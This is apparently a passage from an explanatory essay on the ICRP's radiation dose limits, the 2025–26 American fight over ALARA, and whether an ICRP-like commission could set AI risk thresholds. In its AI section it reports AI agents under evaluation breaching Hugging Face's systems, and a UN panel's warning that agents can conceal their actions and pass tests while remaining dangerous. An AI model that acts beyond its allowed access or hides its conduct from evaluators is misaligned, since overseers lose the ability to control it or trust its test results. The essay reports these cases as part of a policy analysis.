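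Serwer observes that countries have adopted the limits even though the ICRP's members come from a narrow range of places, but the limits may still be unfair to some of those countries. A country with few radiotherapy machines might reasonably strike a different balance between the cost of shielding and the number of patients it can treat, and with only a handful of African members, the ICRP is not well placed to notice. The IAEA partly makes up for this because far more countries have a say there, although the limits are hard to change by that stage.

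The most basic objection is that scientists have no special authority over how much risk other people should bear. The ICRP accepts that its system depends on value judgements, and in 2018 it published an account of the values involved. The central ones are doing good and avoiding harm, prudence, justice and dignity, and the procedural ones are accountability, transparency and inclusiveness. Prudence supports assuming that small doses carry some risk, and justice supports a dose limit for each individual.

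Publishing the values is useful because it makes it easier to argue with the commission, but the values do not determine a dose limit. A person could hold all seven and favour a worker limit of 10 mSv, or of 30. The ICRP has also widened participation through workshops and work with people living in contaminated areas around Chernobyl and Fukushima. This has probably affected its advice on living with contamination more than its dose limits.

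Critics of the ICRP often disagree about whether its limits are too loose or too strict. The European Committee on Radiation Risk, an informal group with roots in the Green movement, recommended in 2010 that workers receive no more than 2 mSv a year and the public no more than 0.1, in each case a tenth of the ICRP's limit. Britain's Health Protection Agency had dismissed the group's earlier work as arbitrary and scientifically unsound. On the other side are the French academies, with their practical threshold, and the American petitioners of 2015. Attacks from both sides show that neither camp has taken over the ICRP, but not that the ICRP is right. For most of the ICRP's history, critics who wanted looser rules had little success with governments, but that has changed in the United States.

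### The American dispute of 2025 and 2026

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which aims to quadruple American nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050. In section 5(b) he told the NRC to reconsider its reliance on the LNT model and on ALARA, and specifically to consider "determinate radiation limits". Under a determinate limit, a plant that stays below the limit complies and has no duty to reduce radiation exposure further.

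In July 2025 the Idaho National Laboratory, a Department of Energy research centre, published a report that went further than the NRC later would. It recommended keeping the worker limit at 50 mSv a year, dropping ALARA below that limit, raising the public limit from 1 to 5 mSv a year, and considering a worker limit of 100 mSv in future. The Department of Energy has since stopped using ALARA at its own sites.

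The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) followed with its proposal in July 2026. Its scientific conclusions are close to the ICRP's. The NRC finds that no alternative to the linear model is ready for use in regulation and that there is no scientific consensus on a threshold for cancer. It cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv, far below the worker limit. It therefore rejects a purely determinate system as unsupported by the evidence, and quotes ICRP publications to justify this.

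The NRC wants to remove ALARA. It argues that inspectors and plant managers have stopped asking whether a reduction in dose is reasonable, and expect one whenever it is possible. Companies vary widely in what they will pay to avoid a given dose, and generally pay much more than the NRC's benchmark. The NRC would instead set fixed actions for each dose level, with stricter measures as a worker approaches the limit. It maintains that complying with these rules would count as optimisation, and that this is consistent with the IAEA's standards.

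That last step is hard to accept, because optimisation is meant to reduce doses further once they are under the limit. The principle adds little if a company can satisfy it simply by following rules designed to keep it under the limit.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, stresses that the dose limits are not changing. The headline numbers would stay the same, but the proposal would also let workers exceed some annual limits if their doses over several years stay within bounds, and let companies apply for higher public limits case by case. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026) reports a further objection from Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. He singled out the standard for radioactive emissions, which would rise from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year for a hypothetical person living at a plant's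 boundary. That is still below the 0.3 mSv ceiling the ICRP recommends for waste disposal, so the higher number departs less from the ICRP's advice than the loss of the duty to go lower.

Lyman would improve ALARA instead of abolishing it, since it already allows trade-offs between dose and cost. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, had expected the NRC to keep the principle and define "reasonable", though she is open to persuasion. The NRC considered clarifying the principle but decided that this would not solve the problem permanently. Supporters of abolishing ALARA say doses will stay low anyway, because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association, promised that plants would not "let everything run up to the limits".

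Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, has mixed views on dropping ALARA. She gives the example of a worker who wears a respirator and protective suit to avoid a small dose, and suffers heat stress that may do more harm than the radiation. But she is also concerned that the proposal leaves the worker limit at 50 mSv, and thinks the United States may need to align with other countries if ALARA goes. Her concern about the limit seems the strongest point in the debate. The NRC had earlier declined to match the ICRP's 20 mSv because workers already received less than that, and ALARA is one of the reasons they did. Dropping ALARA weakens the case for keeping the higher limit.

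The expected savings are small. In its draft analysis, the NRC estimates them at about $9.5 million a year for the whole industry and under $1 million for regulators, not counting benefits it could not quantify. Existing plants would not have to change anything, as Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) also notes. Nieh expects the main gain to come from new, smaller reactors, whose designers would know more clearly what the rules require.

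The ICRP has been restrained in public. In July 2026, its chair, Werner Rühm, spoke at the annual meeting of the American Health Physics Society, in a session on harmonising American policy with international standards. According to the ICRP (2026), he presented the LNT model as a practical framework for decisions under uncertainty and called for "proportionate protection". The commission's account of the speech does not mention the presidential order or the NRC's proposal. Restraint makes sense for an organisation that leaves regulation to governments, but it has left American critics of the proposal to make most of the case for ALARA themselves.

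The rule was still a proposal in early December 2026. Comments closed on 31 August, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 17 February 2027 as the planned date for the final version. Final rules were due within 18 months of the order, by late November 2026, so the NRC has missed the deadline.

The episode has so far shown both the ICRP's influence and its limits. Even when ordered by the president to reconsider the linear model, the NRC could not find a scientific basis for abandoning it. But the NRC was free to propose dropping the duty that the ICRP attaches to the model, and the ICRP could not stop it.

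### The industry turns to the ICRP

On 26 November 2026 the World Nuclear Association, the industry's international trade body, called on the ICRP, governments and regulators to change how they treat very low doses. It wants them to put more emphasis on proportionality, including in the ICRP's next general recommendations, and to weigh all relevant risks instead of radiation alone. It also asks decision-makers to acknowledge the uncertainty at very low doses instead of relying only on LNT, and to set a practical cut-off below which regulators don't need to do anything more.

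The association asks for less than the American petitioners did. It does not call for higher dose limits, and it says it supports optimisation as long as it does not become minimisation. Its account of the evidence is more one-sided. It says there is clear evidence of harm only above about 100 mSv, even for doses spread over a lifetime, whereas INWORKS points to a raised risk below that level.

Still, a trade body with members around the world evidently thinks it worthwhile to lobby a charity with about five paid staff. If the ICRP changes its next recommendations, the IAEA and the EU will probably follow, and the industry will not have to win the same argument in every country. The cut-off may be the easiest request to discuss, because the IAEA's standards already let regulators exempt materials that would give a person no more than about 0.01 mSv a year. The association complains that current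 rules force companies to manage recyclable material as radioactive waste, so the practical question is how far above 0.01 mSv the cut-off could be set.

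## Could a body like the ICRP set safety thresholds for AI?

Several writers mention the ICRP when discussing AI, but none describes in any detail what an AI version of it would do.

### Who has made the comparison

Serwer goes furthest, suggesting that global groups of independent experts might achieve what the ICRP did for radiation in other fields, including AI, air pollution, vaccines, genome editing and arms control. Where no such group emerges, he expects adversarial processes to take over and make reasonable outcomes much harder to reach. He makes this suggestion in a survey of many subjects and does not offer a design for such a group.

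People inside radiation protection have made a similar suggestion. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection*, Romera, Núñez and colleagues (2025) call the ICRP's approach "extraordinarily prudent" and write that aspects of radiation and nuclear governance could be a "reference and inspiration" for governing AI. They discuss UNSCEAR, the IAEA and several treaties before this, so they mean the whole system, not just the ICRP. One of the book's editors, Abel González, is a former vice-chair of the ICRP.

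Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, written for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, compares AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. It mentions the ICRP once, as one of the bodies working alongside the IAEA in the nuclear sector. CFG's companion brief, *AI risk thresholds*, written for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, urges governments to adopt imperfect interim thresholds instead of waiting for certainty. The brief does not name the ICRP, but it cites radiology and food safety as fields where experts set limits by consensus when data were scarce, much as the ICRP did in its early years.

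Other explicit citations are hard to find. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. She covers the IAEA, arms treaties, reactor regulators and liability law, but never mentions the ICRP. Her listed search terms include "IAEA", "CERN" and "arms control" but nothing on radiation protection, so she could have missed a paper about it. A table of precedents in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also omits the ICRP, naming only the IAEA as the representative body for nuclear safety. Many of these writers worry about competition between states and want inspections, which the ICRP has never carried out.

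### Who sets AI thresholds now

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that companies have since published frameworks containing capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model, such as being able to give real help to someone making a biological weapon, that triggers safeguards or a halt. The company generally chooses the level, runs the tests and decides whether the model has reached it.

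Legislators have mostly based AI thresholds on computing power. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and gives its developer extra duties. A 2023 US executive order used 10²⁶ for its reporting rules. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California put the same figure into a state law later that year. These thresholds determine which developers must test and report, but they do not set a limit on acceptable harm.

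Government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute test models and publish research, but the British institute cannot forbid a release. Academics have also drafted thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), for example, addresses both industry and government.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The UN's *AI explained* describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory". The panel released a preliminary report in July 2026. In September it published a brief on an incident that summer, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

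| | UNSCEAR | ICRP | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Scientists in the delegations of 31 states | Thirteen on the Main Commission | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity |
| Who chooses them | Governments | The outgoing commission | The General Assembly |
| Main output | Estimates of exposure and risk | Principles and dose limits | Annual reports and shorter briefs |
| Recommends limits? | No | Yes | No |

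The panel's job is close to UNSCEAR's, though its members are formally more independent of governments. AI has no counterpart to the ICRP.

### Two earlier attempts to copy the ICRP

Scientists have tried to build similar commissions before, with very different results. In 1971 the ICRP considered taking on non-ionising radiation, which includes radio waves and microwaves, but decided against it. The International Radiation Protection Association, a federation of professional societies, set up its own committee on the subject in 1977. In 1992 this committee became an independent body, the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP). Like the ICRP, it has a small commission of unpaid scientists who elect their successors, and it has no legal power.

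ICNIRP has been successful at setting safety limits. It bases its limits for radio waves on the rate at which the body absorbs energy. Harmful heating of the whole body begins at around 4 watts per kilogram, and ICNIRP divides this by 10 for workers and by 50 for the public. The EU recommended ICNIRP's public limits to its members in 1999 and later made limits for workers binding. The United States again used limits from American bodies instead, while Switzerland and Italy set stricter ones for phone masts. Critics make the familiar accusations that ICNIRP chooses like-minded members and dismisses evidence of harm below the heating threshold.

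The International Commission for Protection against Environmental Mutagens and Carcinogens (ICPEMC), founded in 1977, was meant to do for chemicals that damage genes roughly what the ICRP did for radiation. Many of the geneticists in this field had worked on radiation, and in 1975 a committee of the American Environmental Mutagen Society had already suggested measuring each chemical by the dose that does as much genetic damage as one rem (10 mSv) of radiation.

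The unit never came into wide use. The body breaks down each chemical differently, so the equivalent dose depends on the species, the tissue and the type of damage. ICPEMC published useful reviews of test methods and risk estimation into the early 1990s and then gradually became inactive. Governments still regulate chemicals largely one substance or group at a time.

Two cases cannot prove much, but they suggest that setting safety thresholds takes more than a respected commission. ICNIRP had a physical quantity that engineers could measure and an agreed harm to prevent, whereas ICPEMC had to deal with thousands of substances with little in common. In this respect, AI looks more like chemicals than like radio waves.

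### What AI has and what it lacks

AI has no equivalent of the sievert, the common unit that lets a regulator add a dose from radon to a dose from X-rays. Helping someone design a pathogen and breaking into a bank have little in common except that both do damage. Regulators can measure that damage in deaths or money. A risk threshold states the probability and severity of harm above which an activity is unacceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points.

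A radiation worker's badge measures exposure years before any cancer appears, but AI has no equivalent measurement. Computing power can at least be measured in advance, although it is a crude proxy for danger. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of 166 experts and a public consultation, both from 2024. The experts widely agreed that nobody should use computing power alone to decide whether a risk is unacceptable.

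Researchers have linked radiation exposure to harm by following tens of thousands of bomb survivors with estimated doses. For AI, they have incidents, laboratory tests and arguments. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the panel's finding that, in the Hugging Face breach, a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it came together in a real system. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, nor does it treat the uncertainty as reassuring. That seems right, since a single incident can show that something is possible but not how likely it is.

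One participant in the consultation complained that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". An OECD.AI post, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, tells readers to "beware the analogy" with nuclear power and aviation, where thresholds are precise and probabilistic.

AI researchers have an advantage because they can run a dangerous task on the same model thousands of times, whereas radiation researchers may not irradiate people to study the harm. But the UN panel also warns that current training methods can lead agents to conceal their actions, so a model that passes a test may still be dangerous. Radiation researchers don't have this problem, because X-rays behave the same way whether or not anyone is measuring them.

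CFG's appeal to radiology is historically accurate, since the early dose limits were not based on a risk estimate. But those limits were mainly meant to prevent injuries such as burns, which appear soon enough for doctors to notice that a limit is too high. An interim threshold could work in much the same way for AI-assisted fraud or routine cyberattacks, which happen often enough to be counted, but for a catastrophe the correction might come too late. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the UN panel says that governments need scientific evidence to regulate AI well but may miss their chance if they wait until it is conclusive.

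**Independent experts.** AI has plenty of experts, but industry funds much of the research. Four of the 40 members of the UN's AI panel have their main jobs at big American technology firms, according to Oweke in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke, who has negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, doubts whether the panel can keep out the industry's influence. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the companies it has assessed.

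The radiologists who founded the ICRP had a conflict of interest, as AI developers would, but they were protecting their own hands from radiation. An AI developer who sets a threshold too high puts mostly other people at risk. The ICRP's members are unpaid and work on their employers' time, an arrangement that would be awkward to copy because many of the people who know the most capable AI models best work for the companies that built them. Outside experts can measure radiation with a Geiger counter that anyone can buy, but they would need AI companies to give them access to unreleased models.

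By 1990 the ICRP could rely on the IAEA, the Euratom Treaty and national radiation authorities to turn its numbers into law. Behrens and Özcan find that AI companies still mainly manage risk themselves, and that government oversight is mostly based on voluntary commitments. The EU is the main exception, with an AI Office that enforces its rules on general-purpose models. The spread of compute thresholds suggests that lawmakers will adopt a simple number if somebody offers one, even if nearly everyone considers it a poor measure of risk. They might therefore adopt a better one quite quickly, at least in Europe and California.

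The ICRP takes 13 to 17 years between general revisions. At that pace, a commission that issued AI thresholds in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, would still be working on its first update. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years per assessment, but the UN's AI panel is to report every year. The AI panel can also publish briefs between reports, and it released the one on the Hugging Face breach within months. Oweke notes that the briefs get less scientific scrutiny. An AI commission would probably also have to accept less scrutiny in exchange for speed, perhaps by keeping its principles stable and revising the test scores and capability levels every year.

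### One person's dose and everyone's catastrophe

Even with good data, an AI threshold for catastrophe would differ in kind from a dose limit, because a dose limit protects individuals from a harm that strikes them separately. If each of 8 billion people ran an independent one-in-a-million risk of death every year, about 8,000 would die annually, and regulators could use the death count to check whether their rules were working. If there were a one-in-a-million chance each year of an event that killed everyone, each person's risk would be the same, but there would be no deaths to count unless the event happened.

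Safety engineers call the first kind individual risk and the second societal risk. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) trace the distinction to Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, and note that democracies use both measures when they set thresholds.

A catastrophe threshold also has to cover all developers together. Suppose each new model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, and companies released 20 such models a year for ten years. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be

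$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{200} \approx 0.02,$$

or about 1 in 50. The ICRP deals with a similar problem by setting lower ceilings for single sources, but a regulator can add up doses far more easily than guesses about disasters.

Reactor safety is a closer precedent for AI safety thresholds than radiation protection. Behrens and Özcan report that American operators must show that a reactor's chance of failing is below 1 in 10,000 per year, and that the French threshold is ten times stricter. National regulators set these numbers, not the ICRP. Engineers can estimate the chance of reactor failure because they know roughly how often pumps and valves fail, but they have no comparable failure rates for an AI agent's goals.

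*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises another difficulty. Ordinary risk assessment combines probability with severity, and the severity of an existential catastrophe looks infinite, so even a negligible chance seems unacceptable. The paper suggests easing the problem with ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a British principle similar to ALARA, under which a developer may stop reducing a risk when further reduction would cost grossly more than it gains. This does not quite work, because if the harm is infinite, no cost is out of proportion and the developer can never stop. Somebody still has to decide what chance of catastrophe people should accept.

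### Who should decide?

Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. Because estimates of AI risk are unreliable, they recommend that for now companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally wanted several stakeholders involved in setting thresholds. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the average rating was −1.43 for companies setting thresholds alone and −0.42 for governments doing so. The statements on who should set thresholds covered companies, governments and stakeholder panels but not an independent expert commission, so the survey doesn't show whether participants would support an AI version of the ICRP. The results do suggest that such a body would be expected to set thresholds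 outsiders can verify, since the statement that thresholds should be verifiable had the highest average agreement, at 1.56. Nearly a third of participants neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical.

Historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser doubt that experts can be left to regulate themselves. Their essay in Issues in Science and Technology, *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, revisits the 1975 Asilomar meeting, often cited as a triumph of scientific self-restraint, where biologists proposed safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms. But in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a local review board held public meetings twice a week in the autumn of 1976, and the city then required a biohazards committee and laboratory inspections that went beyond the federal rules. Biotechnology still flourished there. Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that oversight needs regular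 review and people from outside the research community.

Khlaaf and Myers West are more hostile to expert control. They argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to democratic institutions. They also argue that these groups have used talk of an arms race and of speculative existential dangers to weaken established safety thresholds, especially for military uses. They cite Starr's view that a technologist's job in a democracy ends with measuring the risk.

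By Starr's standard, UNSCEAR is acceptable but the ICRP is not, because it also recommends how much risk people should bear. Khlaaf and Myers West also write that American safety thresholds came largely from broad democratic deliberation. That account does not fit radiation very well, because small groups of specialists chose the early dose limits and legislators became involved later.

The best reply on behalf of expert bodies is that they only make recommendations. The ICRP publishes its reasoning, and any government can reject its limits, as the United States did with 20 mSv. Without such a body, the public would not necessarily have more say over AI thresholds, because companies currently write most of them. An independent commission would at least give legislators a number to debate that did not come from the companies they regulate.

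The weakness of this reply is that many governments copy the ICRP's numbers because they lack the expertise to work out their own, so the commission often makes the most important choice. Splitting the work would help. After public debate, a legislature or regulator could state what chance of catastrophe it will tolerate, and a commission could work out which capabilities and safeguards keep a model below it. Companies might resist, since private-sector participants in the survey were on average neutral about basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, while the others leaned in favour. The commission would also need to estimate how likely a given capability is to lead to disaster, which nobody can yet do reliably.
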